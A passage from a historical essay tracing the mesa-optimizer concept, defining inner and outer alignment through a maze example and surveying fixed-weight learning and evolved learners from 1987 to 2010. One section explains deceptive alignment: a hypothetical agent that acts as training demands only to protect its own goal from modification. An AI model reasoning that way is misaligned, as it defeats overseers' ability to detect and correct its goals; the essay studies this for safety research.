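# The intellectual history of the mesa-optimizer concept, from learned learning algorithms to "Risks from Learned Optimization"

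## What a mesa-optimizer is and how claims about its ancestry can be checked

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning system that runs its own optimization process, possibly towards a goal other than the one its designers trained it on. The word comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, a theoretical paper on the safety of future AI systems. Several of the ideas behind the word are older and come from neural-network experiments of the late 1980s, computer simulations of evolution, and online discussion of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend.

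### A maze with red doors

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a software agent trained to find its way through mazes. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. A rule that gave 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise would have produced the same rewards in those mazes. Suppose the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors. It might reliably go to the blue door, reliably go to the red objects, or, as they add in a footnote, get lost. The training scores cannot show which it will do, because an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would both have scored perfectly.

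The training procedure here is the *base optimizer*, the outer process that searches for a system that scores well on some criterion. That criterion, reward for reaching doors, is the *base objective*. If the agent compares possible routes and picks the one that scores best on a criterion it represents internally, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and that internal criterion is its *mesa-objective*. An agent with the mesa-objective "reach red things" is *pseudo-aligned*, meaning that its objective matches the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

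*Inner alignment* is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and the red-seeking agent lacks it. *Outer alignment* is agreement between the base objective and what the designers want. If the engineers wanted an agent that leaves the building, rewarding it for reaching any door would be a failure of outer alignment, because the door of a broom cupboard would also count. Even an agent whose mesa-objective was to reach any door would still do the wrong thing.

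Evan Hubinger told a variant of the story in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The training mazes are small, with a green arrow at the exit, while the later mazes are larger, with the arrow somewhere in the middle. An agent that cannot navigate the larger mazes is merely incompetent. Hubinger worried about an agent that navigates them very well but heads for the arrow, because the skill has carried over to the new setting and the goal has not.

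### How the outer search works

In most modern machine learning the outer search is gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights, and a loss function $L$ measures how badly the network does with a given set of weights $\theta$. Gradient descent works out which small change of the weights would lower the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats:

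$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The loss ordinarily depends on the network's outputs and has no term for any goal the network may follow in producing them, so training can produce a red-seeker as easily as a door-seeker.

Reinforcement learning trains the maze agent. The agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Natural selection can also be a base optimizer, with reproductive success as the criterion, and so can computer programs that imitate it.

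A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries part of its internal activity, its activations, over to the next step as a memory. Because the activations can keep a running record of events while the weights stay constant, the network can get better at a task after training has stopped. This is called *fixed-weight learning*. *Meta-learning* means training a system on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones, whether through fixed-weight learning or another method.

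### Being optimized and optimizing

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent and route planners are both optimizers in this sense. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Most image classifiers are similar, in that training has optimized them for low error but they do not in general optimize anything themselves.

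The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan's blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which argues against defining optimizers by their effects alone. Under such a definition, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. Filan conceded that the bottle cap was not a decisive counterexample, since some definitions already exclude anything that is easier to describe as a rigid object, and added the liver as a second example. Without a working liver, Filan would be dead and earning nothing, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes Filan's bank balance. Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system. One reader replied that a genuine optimizer would keep the water in under a much wider range of circumstances, including hostile ones, which is again a test of behaviour.

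Because a mesa-optimizer is defined by its internals rather than its behaviour, the agent's trip to the red objects in the maze does not prove that it is one. An agent with a fixed reflex to turn towards red might make the same trip. On AXRP, Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, was mostly a collection of heuristics, even though it appeared to be trying to win. He defended the internal definition on practical grounds, arguing that training tends to produce some internal structures more than others, especially simple ones, so nobody can estimate how often it will produce an optimizer without saying what an optimizer looks like inside.

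The definition is hard to apply, however. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition and that researchers could see little of what goes on in a network. Even full access to a system's internals may mislead. Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave Hubinger the example of a badly written maze program that finds short paths by using a function called "my_maximizer" to minimize a variable called "my_utility", which holds the path length. Hubinger answered that the program's mesa-objective is the reverse of what the labels suggest. So an old experiment may have produced a network that behaves as if it searches, without anyone having shown that it does search.

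Hubinger and colleagues also clarify that the mesa-optimizer is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and not a separate agent inside it.

### Meta-optimization and mesa-optimization

The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". In *meta-optimization*, researchers set out to produce an optimizer. *Celo2* (2026), a current example, describes a network that takes in the weights and gradients of another network and computes the next update, replacing a hand-written rule such as Adam, a standard refinement of gradient descent. Training this learned optimizer takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, it trains another network, and in the outer loop, the researchers' procedure adjusts it according to how well that training went.

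In *mesa-optimization* the task can be anything. For example, the base optimizer might search for a network that gets through mazes, and a network that plans its routes happens to be good at that. Hubinger placed a meta-optimizer one level above ordinary training and a mesa-optimizer one level below.

The distinction between meta-optimization and mesa-optimization is less clear in practice. Meta-learning researchers can train a recurrent network across many environments in the hope that a learning algorithm will form in its activations, without writing that algorithm themselves. Hubinger and colleagues described this as meta-learning that uses mesa-optimization, and judged it the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues had trained a recurrent network to do the work of gradient descent. "Risks from Learned Optimization"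 cites their result both as an example of meta-optimization and, separately, as evidence that a recurrent network can learn an optimization algorithm at all.

### Four parts with separate histories

Mesa-optimization combines several ideas that can hold separately:

- A learned algorithm inside fixed weights. After training ends, the network still carries out a procedure such as learning or search. A recurrent network that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game in its first few rounds has this, and it need not have any goal that conflicts with its training.
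- An inner objective that can diverge. The system has a standard of success that training shaped but did not copy from the base objective. Designers may provide for this on purpose. In MuZero, a game-playing system that Hubinger discussed on AXRP, programmers wrote the search procedure by hand and training supplied the values that the search tries to maximize.
- A search that yields an agent without anyone intending it. Someone looks for a good solution to an ordinary problem, and the best solution found turns out to pursue goals. Hubinger and colleagues treated this as a safety problem in its own right, apart from the question of whether the goals are the right ones.
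- Deception during training. Suppose the red-seeking agent has worked out that training will alter it if it ignores doors. It then has a reason to walk to doors for as long as training lasts and to red objects afterwards. This is *deceptive alignment*, in which a misaligned system acts as the base objective demands because that protects its own objective from modification.

Deceptive alignment requires an inner objective that already differs from the training objective, along with some knowledge of the training process. The other parts of the concept don't require deception. A paper from 1990 could therefore be a real forerunner of the learned-algorithm part and have no bearing on deceptive alignment, so a claim about ancestry should name the part it concerns.

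### Three kinds of link

Readers who know the mesa-optimizer concept will recognise parts of it in much older work, but resemblance is poor evidence that the concept came from that work. Quentin Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, gave the example of Marsilius of Padua, a medieval political writer who contrasted the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars argued over whether Marsilius held the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner thought the debate meaningless because Marsilius was drawing on Aristotle, while the doctrine grew out of a reading of Roman history that nobody put forward until about two centuries after Marsilius died. Skinner warned that historians who are reminded of one text by another may start to speak of "influence" where there was none.

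It helps to distinguish three kinds of link. A *documented influence* is a link to earlier work, supported by a citation, an acknowledgement or testimony. An *independent parallel* is a similar idea that someone reached without known contact with the other work. A *retrospective link* is a connection that later writers were the first to draw.

The bottle cap example is an unusually clear case of documented influence. "Risks from Learned Optimization" cites Filan's post in the sentence where the bottle cap appears. The post ends by thanking Abram Demski, who came up with the example in conversation, and Hubinger and colleagues also thank Demski in their paper. According to comments beneath Filan's post, the example helped motivate the paper's emphasis on internals, and Demski deserves somewhere between half and all of the credit for it. Without Filan's closing thanks, a reader could not have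 traced the example from the 2019 paper's references back to that conversation.

In the history section of *Mesa-Optimization*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, Rice, Bensinger and Bloom link the concept to two earlier ideas. The first is "optimization daemons", the earlier alignment term for optimizers that arise inside a system under strong optimization pressure. Hubinger and colleagues cite that term in a footnote and hope to replace it, so the influence is documented. The second is a message that Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003, which the entry's editors call "a similar idea". The message is not among the 2019 paper's 35 references, and Dai is not in its acknowledgements, so on that evidence the link is retrospective. The editors may well be right about the resemblance, but it does not show whether any of the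 five authors had the message in mind.

A missing citation is also weak evidence that an idea arose independently. In *Problems of citation analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) studied the content of biogeography articles and found that most of the influence on them went uncited, and that some types of influential article were cited while others were not. Alignment researchers worked out many of their ideas in blog posts, comment threads and conversation, so at least as much influence probably goes uncited in their field. Calling an idea an independent parallel therefore takes further evidence, such as a statement by the later author that they did not know the earlier work, or dates too close for either author to have read the other.

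Positive evidence also varies in strength. A citation shows that the authors knew a work, not that they took an idea from it. General thanks for feedback show little more than contact. A footnote in the 2019 paper that thanks Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, for one particular distinction is much stronger evidence because it identifies what came from whom. Shared vocabulary counts for more when the word is unusual, so "daemon" in this sense is better evidence of influence than "optimizer", which is widely used. A word can also be borrowed without the idea, as when Hubinger and colleagues took the prefix "mesa" from an article by Joe Cheal on what the opposite of "meta" might be. Testimony can fill gaps in the printed sources, though memory is fallible.

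A claim about ancestry can also be checked against what the earlier author claimed to have shown. Skinner held that a historian cannot describe people as doing something they could not themselves have understood as a description of what they did. He also called it a mistake to write histories that trace one concept through time. That objection counts against searching for the first person to "have" the idea of mesa-optimization, but much less against asking which texts, examples and conversations *Risks from Learned Optimization* drew on, or what an experimenter in 1990 thought a result showed. The public vocabulary dates from 31 May 2019, when Hubinger, under the username evhub (2019), posted the five-author paper on the Alignment Forum and presented "mesa-optimization" as a neologism. When Yan Duan and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had trained a network that does reinforcement learning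 inside its own activations, they were claiming a learned algorithm. Reading a warning about misaligned goals into that result is a later interpretation and should be attributed to whoever made it.

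## Neural networks that learn without changing their weights, 1987 to 2001

By 1990 researchers had proved that fixed-weight learning is possible, and in 2001 researchers used gradient descent to train networks with random initial weights to learn this way. The first part of the mesa-optimizer concept, a learned algorithm inside fixed weights, therefore predates the term by almost thirty years. An inner goal that differs from the outer one is much harder to find in this work, mostly because the designers gave the inner learner its error signal.

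### A learning rule stored in activations

A fixed-weight learner keeps in its activations what ordinary training would store in the weights. Let $h(t)$ stand for all the activations at step $t$, $x(t)$ for the current input, $y(t-1)$ for the correct answer to the previous input, and $\theta$ for the weights. The network then follows

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t), y(t-1); \theta)$$

where $F$ is the computation that the wiring carries out. The weights have no time index because they do not change, so whatever the network picks up about the current task has to go into $h$.

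Suppose the task is to predict $y$ from $x$, the true relation is $y = 3x$, and the number 3 appears nowhere in the weights. One activation, $w$, serves as the running estimate of the multiplier, and the network's prediction is $wx$. The weights are set so that after each example $w$ changes by this rule (for simplicity, the answer arrives together with its input):

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - wx)\,x$$

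The term in brackets is the prediction error, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. This is gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - wx)^2$, the same rule that would change a weight in ordinary training. With $x = 1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $w$ starting at 0, the first error is 3, so $w$ becomes 1.5. The next error is 1.5, which takes $w$ to 2.25, and the one after that takes it to 2.625. The error halves each time, so $w$ approaches 3.

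If the relation now changes to $y = -x$, the next example moves $w$ from 2.625 to 0.8125, and another moves it to about −0.09, on the way to −1. The network's weights are the same while it learns to negate its input as they were when it had learned to triple it. They encode the learning procedure, including the step size, while the activations store what the network has learned so far.

An engineer can write a learning algorithm into a network's weights by hand, or an outer optimizer can search for weights that make the network a good learner. Only the second method produces a *learned* learning algorithm, which mesa-optimization requires.

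### Learning how to learn, 1987 to 1991

In *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that no small set of algorithms can capture learning. He wrote that a system should solve each problem and improve the strategies it uses to solve it, then improve how it improves those strategies, and so on. He proposed applying some initial strategies to themselves so that better ones could evolve under pressure from the environment. This requires a system that can inspect and alter all its relevant parts.

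In his thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber drew one approach from symbol-manipulating learning programs such as EURISKO and another from neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that imitate natural selection). To illustrate the second approach, he built a simple programming language that could refer to and extend itself, and put it under pressure to organise itself. The thesis reports that the few results did not show a concrete case of self-reference, and that the available computers were clearly too weak to make one likely. It set out a research programme but contained no fixed-weight learner. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn*, Schmidhuber (2020) called it the first in a long series of publications on the subject.

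Yoshua and Samy Bengio took up a narrower problem, which they could state as ordinary optimization. Their technical report, which Yoshua Bengio announced in Neuron Digest (1990), an emailed newsletter for neural-network researchers, treats the rule by which a synapse changes as a mathematical function with adjustable parameters. A very simple rule of this kind might be

$$\Delta w = \phi_1\,ab + \phi_2\,w$$

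where $a$ and $b$ are the activities of the neurons on either side of the connection. The inputs to the rule are all local to the synapse. An outer search then tunes the parameters $\phi$ until networks that follow the rule learn well. The Bengios gave particular attention to gradient descent and genetic algorithms as ways to do the tuning.

A rule tuned on one task might work only for that task, so they made many synapses share the same function across a population of networks with different tasks. Some networks were to learn hard mappings, as in pattern recognition. Others were to reproduce behavior that biologists had observed in animals, such as habituation, or conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia* and in the rabbit's eyelid reflex. *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, the version written with Jocelyn Cloutier, describes the procedure as a joint optimization of the rule and the networks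 that use it. They wanted a biologically plausible rule that could also solve difficult tasks, and a tool for finding what was missing from the theory of how neural networks learn.

The method eventually produced a rule that outperformed backpropagation, the usual way of computing how each weight affects the error, on a set of classification tasks. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994), in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, let the search change the form of the rule as well as its parameters. The best rule they found resembled backpropagation with the derivative cubed.

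While one of these networks learns a task, its weights change but the parameters $\phi$ stay constant. In the general equation above, $\phi$ therefore takes the place of $\theta$, and the weights are part of the changing state $h$.

### A proof that constant weights are enough

Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that change weights. The theorem covers most of the networks and learning algorithms in use at the time. They concluded that a system may show learning behaviour without any change in its synapses, and illustrated this by transforming a backpropagation network into a fixed-weight one.

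Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, later laid out the idea behind such a conversion for a single synapse, leaving aside some details of timing. A learning algorithm computes the synapse's new weight from its input, its output, an error signal and its old weight:

$$W_{\text{new}} = f(x, y, \delta, W_{\text{old}})$$

Neural networks can approximate functions of this kind, so a small network can replace $f$. It has to be recurrent, because a signal circulating in a loop must now store the old weight. Since $W$ is now a signal rather than a property of a connection, a unit that multiplies two incoming signals replaces the original synapse. If the engineer wants only standard neurons, an equivalent group of them can replace the multiplying unit. Once every synapse has been replaced this way, the resulting network learns as the original did without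 changing any of its weights.

The motives were practical and biological. In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, Cotter and Conwell (1991) wrote that the transformed backpropagation network would suit implementation on chips or in optical hardware. They also concluded that understanding a living network may require determining fixed parameters distributed throughout it.

Cotter and Conwell translated an existing learning algorithm into constant weights rather than using a search to find one. Their result supports the claim that networks can learn without changing their weights, but it isn't evidence about whether training would ever produce such a network.

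### Networks that rewrite their own weights

Schmidhuber's approach in the early 1990s was to let training shape the learning procedure while keeping the weights changeable. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) describes two networks without recurrent connections. Gradient descent trains the first to produce changes in the weights of the second, which can vary very quickly in response to the input. In a simple version of such a scheme, the second network's table of weights follows

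$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t \otimes k_t$$

where $v_t$ and $k_t$ are lists of numbers that depend on the current input, and $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of one by each entry of the other. Adding the product stores an association between the two lists.

The method was meant to provide efficient short-term memory, since a single fast weight might hold information that would otherwise take up a whole unit. Two experiments with unknown time delays illustrated it, including one that temporarily bound variables to values. After training, the first network's weights stay fixed, while the second network's "weights" are part of the system's temporary state. Whether this is learning without weight changes therefore depends partly on what we call a weight.

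The first network still had weights that only gradient descent could alter. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network that Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, removed that limit on paper, with a recurrent network that can read and change all of its own weights, including those that control the reading and changing. Each connection has a binary address, so a network with 1,000 connections needs addresses of ten digits. Some output units spell out the address of a weight to read, and an input unit then receives that weight's value. Other output units spell out the address of a weight to modify, and one more, $\Delta$, gives the size of the change:

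$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\big(\lVert \text{adr}(w_{ij}) - \text{mod}(t) \rVert^2\big)$$

Here $\text{mod}(t)$ is the address the network outputs. The value of $g$ is close to 1 when that address matches the connection's own and close to 0 otherwise, so only the chosen weight changes noticeably.

The network also has special inputs, the "eval" units, that carry its errors. For each output they report the difference between the target $d_k$ and the actual output $o_k$ one step earlier. The outer training minimizes the sum of the squares of those same differences over the whole sequence:

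$$\text{eval}_k(t+1) = d_k(t) - o_k(t), \qquad E^{\text{total}} = \sum_t \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k \text{eval}_k(t+1)^2$$

During a sequence, the network may change its own weights in ways quite unlike gradient descent. When the sequence ends, the training procedure discards those changes and uses gradient descent to adjust only the weights the network started with.

Schmidhuber argued that a self-modifying system could not be allowed to change everything about itself. Algorithms that lead to desirable evaluations must always win out over others, and the system may not change this "basic rule of the game". *An 'Introspective' Network that Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 1993) likewise defines the usefulness of a self-modification strictly by evaluations from the environment, and allows the network to depart from gradient descent only if this helps to minimize the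 total error.

That condition is a limited safeguard, because gradient descent favours starting weights whose self-modifications lowered the error on the training sequences. Nothing in the equations stops the network from modifying itself in a way that raises the error on a later sequence of a different kind. The passage was about protecting the outer criterion from change, and Schmidhuber did not go on to consider a network whose self-modifications met that criterion in training but served some other standard.

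No experiments supported any of this. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber called the design a thought experiment meant to show that such algorithms are possible. The training procedure has to track how every weight depends on every starting weight, which for 1,000 connections means updating a million quantities at each step. Schmidhuber also expected the error surface to have many local minima, where every small change increases the error even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) that this was perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning, but that its generality made the learning rules very hard to train.

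### From designed learners to trained ones

In *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) returned to networks whose weights never change. They designed and tested four, using units that can multiply signals as well as add them. Two had standard backpropagation embedded in their weights. The other two used a more efficient rule, also based on gradient descent, which the researchers found while trying variations in the wiring. All four learned both Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1, and continuous ones.

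The networks tolerated small errors in most of their weights, but the weights in the loops that stored what a network had learned had to be accurate to within 0.5 per cent. The earlier example suggests why. If the loop holding $w$ kept only 90 per cent of its value at each step, $w$ would settle at 2.5 instead of 3, however many examples arrived. If the loop lost only 0.5 per cent at each step, $w$ would settle at about 2.97.

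Younger, Conwell and Cotter also considered evolving networks for a particular class of problem, and analysed how the cost of learning varies with the weights. Two years later, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) replaced evolution with gradient descent in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*. They observed that earlier neural systems of this kind had relied on genetic algorithms, which need too many computations to handle a network with many weights. They started from the idea that any recurrent network is already a learning machine, though a very bad one when its weights are random. Because the network's errors vary smoothly with its weights, gradient descent can make it better.

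The training algorithm itself needed no modification, only a different kind of data. In ordinary training, all examples come from one function that the network has to fit. Hochreiter and colleagues used many sequences, each drawn from a different function. At step $j$ the network received the arguments $x(j)$ and the correct result for the previous step, $y(j-1)$, and had to output $y(j)$. They held back the current answer because the network could otherwise have copied it straight to the output. Training penalized every wrong output, including the unavoidable ones at the start of a sequence, so the outer loss was in effect

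$$L(\theta) = \sum_k \sum_j \big(f_k(x_k(j)) - o_k(j)\big)^2$$

where $f_k$ is the function behind sequence $k$ and $o_k(j)$ is the network's output. A network cannot make this small by memorizing one function. It has to work out quickly, from the answers so far, which function it is facing.

#### Which networks succeeded

The first comparison used 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two arguments, leaving out "exclusive or" and its negation, which are harder for simple networks. An Elman network, an early type of recurrent network, failed, as did fully recurrent networks trained with two other methods. One of these reached a mean squared error of 0.21 on test data, where always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. A Long Short-Term Memory network, or LSTM, succeeded with an error of 0.038.

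An LSTM contains memory cells, each with a loop that feeds its value back to itself unchanged. Gates control what enters and leaves the cell. Hochreiter and colleagues expected such cells to help because all examples of a function are equally informative, so an early one should affect the final output as much as a late one. Each later update of the network's state multiplies an example's influence by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, an example seen 34 steps earlier keeps about 3 per cent of its influence. The factors should therefore average out to 1, which the loop in a memory cell provides.

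The comparison is less conclusive about the networks that failed, because they may have failed as much because of their training as their architecture. One of the training methods traced the effect of a weight back through only two time steps, a severe handicap on a task that depends on remembering many examples.

#### How quickly the trained networks learned

Hochreiter and colleagues then trained LSTMs on three families of functions. Besides the Boolean ones there were "semi-linear" functions, $0.5\,(1 + \tanh(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3))$, and quadratic functions

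$$a x_1^2 + b x_2^2 + c x_1x_2 + d x_1 + e x_2 + f$$

with results scaled to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. In both continuous families they drew the coefficients at random between −1 and 1.

| Function family | Examples per function in training | Passes through the training data | Test error (mean squared) | Examples needed for a new function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Boolean functions | 64 | 1,000 | 0.038 | 6 |
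| All 16 Boolean functions | 256 | 800 | 0.0058 | 6 |
| Semi-linear, short sequences | 64 | 10,000 | 0.0008 | 10 |
| Semi-linear, long sequences | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.0025 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.00068 | 35 |

The errors are averages over whole sequences, including the early steps, before the network has seen enough examples to identify the function. For all 16 Boolean functions, an average error of 0.0058 over 256 examples adds up to about 1.5. Six blind guesses of 0.5 would produce the same total error, which fits the report that the network needed about six examples. The companion paper by Younger and colleagues gives about ten. Either figure is close to the best possible, because identifying the function with certainty requires all four input combinations, and it takes a little over eight random examples on average to cover them.

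However, the Boolean case has only 16 functions, and the network was trained on all of them. Learning there amounted to identifying which of these functions was being presented. The continuous families are the better evidence, since a test function's coefficients almost certainly did not appear in training.

The quadratic learner was the largest network, with 5,373 weights. Its first hidden layer had twelve memory cells and six ordinary units, and its second had 40 more. Hochreiter and colleagues began with 100 examples per function, to favour fast learning, and then raised the number to 1,000. The typical test error was about 0.026 on outputs that ranged over 0.6. They knew of no iterative learning algorithm with comparable performance. A non-iterative method could do better if the function was already known to be quadratic, because solving a set of equations would give its six coefficients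 exactly from six suitable examples. The network had to discover from the training data that the functions were quadratic.

The semi-linear results show that the outer training conditions shaped how the inner learner behaved, even though nobody had programmed in a preference for speed or precision. When sequences were short, early mistakes made up a large part of the total error, and training produced a learner that needed 10 examples. With long sequences, early mistakes mattered less, and the resulting learner needed 50 examples but had a largest remaining error of 0.05 instead of 0.07.

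#### What the memory cells contained

Younger and colleagues examined the memory cells of the trained networks, though they warned that extracting rules from a recurrent network is very difficult. The Boolean learner's cells held a four-digit binary code for the 16 functions. The semi-linear learner's cells held three continuous values, matching the three coefficients that define a function in that family.

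The quadratic learner also generated continuous values, along with a signal roughly proportional to one divided by the step number. Younger and colleagues believed that the network used this signal to give errors near the start of a sequence more influence and so learn faster. A shrinking step size is sensible. If $\eta$ in the worked example were $1/t$ instead of 0.5, $w$ would be the equally weighted average of all the answers so far.

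These observations bear on whether the networks were optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires an internal search. The quadratic learner may have been adjusting its estimates step by step to reduce an error. The Boolean learner's code suggests something closer to looking up which of 16 known functions fits, which need not involve search. Nobody established which algorithm either network used.

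All of this work aimed to improve learning. Hochreiter and colleagues wanted machines that, like experienced people, learn a new task faster and more accurately because of what they have learned before, and they mentioned lifelong learning and autonomous robots as uses. But they produced only a fast learner for one family of functions. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025), a thesis written under Schmidhuber's supervision, describes the same limit in most later meta-learning, where the learners adapt very quickly to tasks like those in training but generalize poorly to different ones. *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN* (Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin, 2002) reviewed the field and argued that adaptive behaviour with fixed weights is a natural consequence of prior training. This suggested that fixed-weight learning might arise without special design, although the training data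 in the 2001 experiments had been built to produce it.

### Why the inner error left little room for another goal

A mesa-objective can differ from the base objective without being penalized only where both lead to the same behavior in training, as in the mazes where every door was red. In most of the early work on fixed-weight learning, the designers ruled this out, usually without thinking about it, by giving the inner learner the correct answers.

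When engineers wrote backpropagation into a network by hand, they also chose the inner error. In Schmidhuber's self-referential network, the eval units carry the same differences that the outer training squares and sums. The synaptic rules of the Bengios and Cloutier are a partial exception, because a rule with purely local inputs need not represent an error at all. The measure of success may exist only in the outer search that tunes the rule.

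The 2001 experiments are the most interesting case, because nobody wrote an inner error into those networks. They received the previous answer, and gradient descent decided what they did with it. Suppose training had produced a learner with a slightly wrong standard, one that followed

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y + b - wx)\,x$$

for some constant $b$. With $x = 1$, the estimate would settle at $y + b$, and the network would go on to pay a penalty of $b^2$ at every later step, on every function. The outer gradient would push $b$ towards zero. A cruder substitute, such as a cue in the inputs that happens to go along with the right answer, was not available either. The arguments $x_1$ and $x_2$ carry no information about the randomly drawn coefficients of a quadratic function, so only the earlier answers could tell the network which function it was facing.

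The outer loss measures error against the true function, while the inner learner can only fit the answers it receives as input, so a small gap remains between the two objectives. A trained network given false answers would presumably learn the false function. In the later vocabulary, this could be called a mesa-objective that matched the base objective only in training. But any learning algorithm that fits its data as given does the same, and a designer would probably expect it.

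Failure on an unfamiliar family of functions would not be evidence of a different goal either, because the learner may just be incompetent, like the agent that cannot navigate the larger mazes. For example, a learner that stores only a single multiplier cannot learn $y = 3x + 1$ because it has nowhere to store the constant 1.

Neither Hochreiter and colleagues nor the companion paper by Younger and colleagues discussed an inner goal that differs from the outer one. They had little reason to, because their networks received the correct answer at every step. The question matters more when no one supplies the answers and the learner must judge its own actions by a standard that the outer search has also shaped, as in simulations that evolved an organism's rewards along with its behaviour.

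## Evolved learners with rewards of their own, 1987 to 2010

In a simulation of evolving learners, each individual needs a standard for judging whether its behaviour is improving. In the earliest simulations, the programmers supplied this standard. By 1990 two researchers had let evolution shape it, so an agent could inherit a desire for things that did not help it survive. Work in 2009 and 2010 then showed that the best reward to give a learner can differ from the outer criterion. These are clear forerunners of the second part of the mesa-optimizer concept, an inner objective that can diverge from the outer one, although the researchers mostly regarded the divergence as useful or biologically interesting.

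### How learning can guide evolution

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in 1896 that learning can affect the course of evolution, even though organisms do not pass on what they learn through their genes. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tested this idea, known as the Baldwin effect, in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, using a deliberately extreme case. Their organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if every one is set correctly, so 19 correct settings are no better than none. Without learning, evolution can find the right one of the $2^{20}$ combinations (a little over a million) only by chance.

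Each organism has 20 genes, one per connection. A gene can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (a switch that the organism sets for itself). Learning is as crude as possible. On each trial the organism sets all its switches at random, and if it hits on the good network it stops and keeps those settings. The population had 1,000 organisms, each with 1,000 trials, and an organism's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

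$$1 + \frac{19n}{1000}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials it had left when it found the good network. An organism that never found it scored 1, and one born with it scored 20.

In the first generation about half the genes were ?, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. A single wrong gene makes the good network unreachable, so only about $0.75^{20}$ of the organisms, or three in a thousand, had any chance of learning it. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 1/1,024 chance of success on each trial, and roughly a 62 per cent chance within its lifetime. A descendant with only five switches needs 32 trials on average and scores about 19.4. Each additional correct gene therefore brings an advantage. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the model, notes that without learning, a partial set of the required genes would be useless.

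The simulated population found the good network after producing far fewer than a million organisms. The same search without learning never solved the problem. Some switches remained, however, because there was very little selection pressure to replace the last few with correct genes. An organism with two switches left needs only about four trials and loses less than half a per cent of its fitness.

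The part of the paper most relevant to the history of inner objectives is a footnote, in which Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that their organism must be able to recognize when it has the good network, and that this ability must exist before learning can guide evolution. They wrote the test for the good network into their simulation, and it checked for the same network that earned extra fitness, so the organism's standard of success could not differ from evolution's. They added that some traits that genes now specify may once have been "behavioral goals" of an organism's ancestors.

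### A genetic search for learning rules

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms all learned in the same way. David Chalmers, now best known as a philosopher of mind, cited their model in *The Evolution of Learning* (1990) but let the learning procedure itself evolve. His simulation starts with rules that teach a network nothing and selects for rules that leave networks better adapted at the end of their lives.

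The networks had a single layer of connections. A rule could use four pieces of information about a connection: the activity $a$ of the input unit, the activity $o$ of the output unit, the correct output $t$, and the current weight $w$. The change in the weight was

$$\Delta w = k_0(k_1w + k_2a + k_3o + k_4t + k_5wa + k_6wo + k_7wt + k_8ao + k_9at + k_{10}ot)$$

A 35-bit genome specified the numbers $k_0$ to $k_{10}$. Five bits set the overall scale $k_0$, and three bits set each of the others to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4.

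To score a rule, Chalmers created networks with random weights, let each one practise a simple classification task for ten passes through the examples, and measured how many errors remained. A score of 50 per cent meant that the network had learned nothing. Each evolutionary run used 20 tasks and a population of 40 genomes over 1,000 generations. The rules initially scored between 40 and 60 per cent. The best rule from each of ten runs scored between 79.2 and 98.3 per cent, with a mean of 92.3.

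One run produced

$$\Delta w = 4a(t - o)$$

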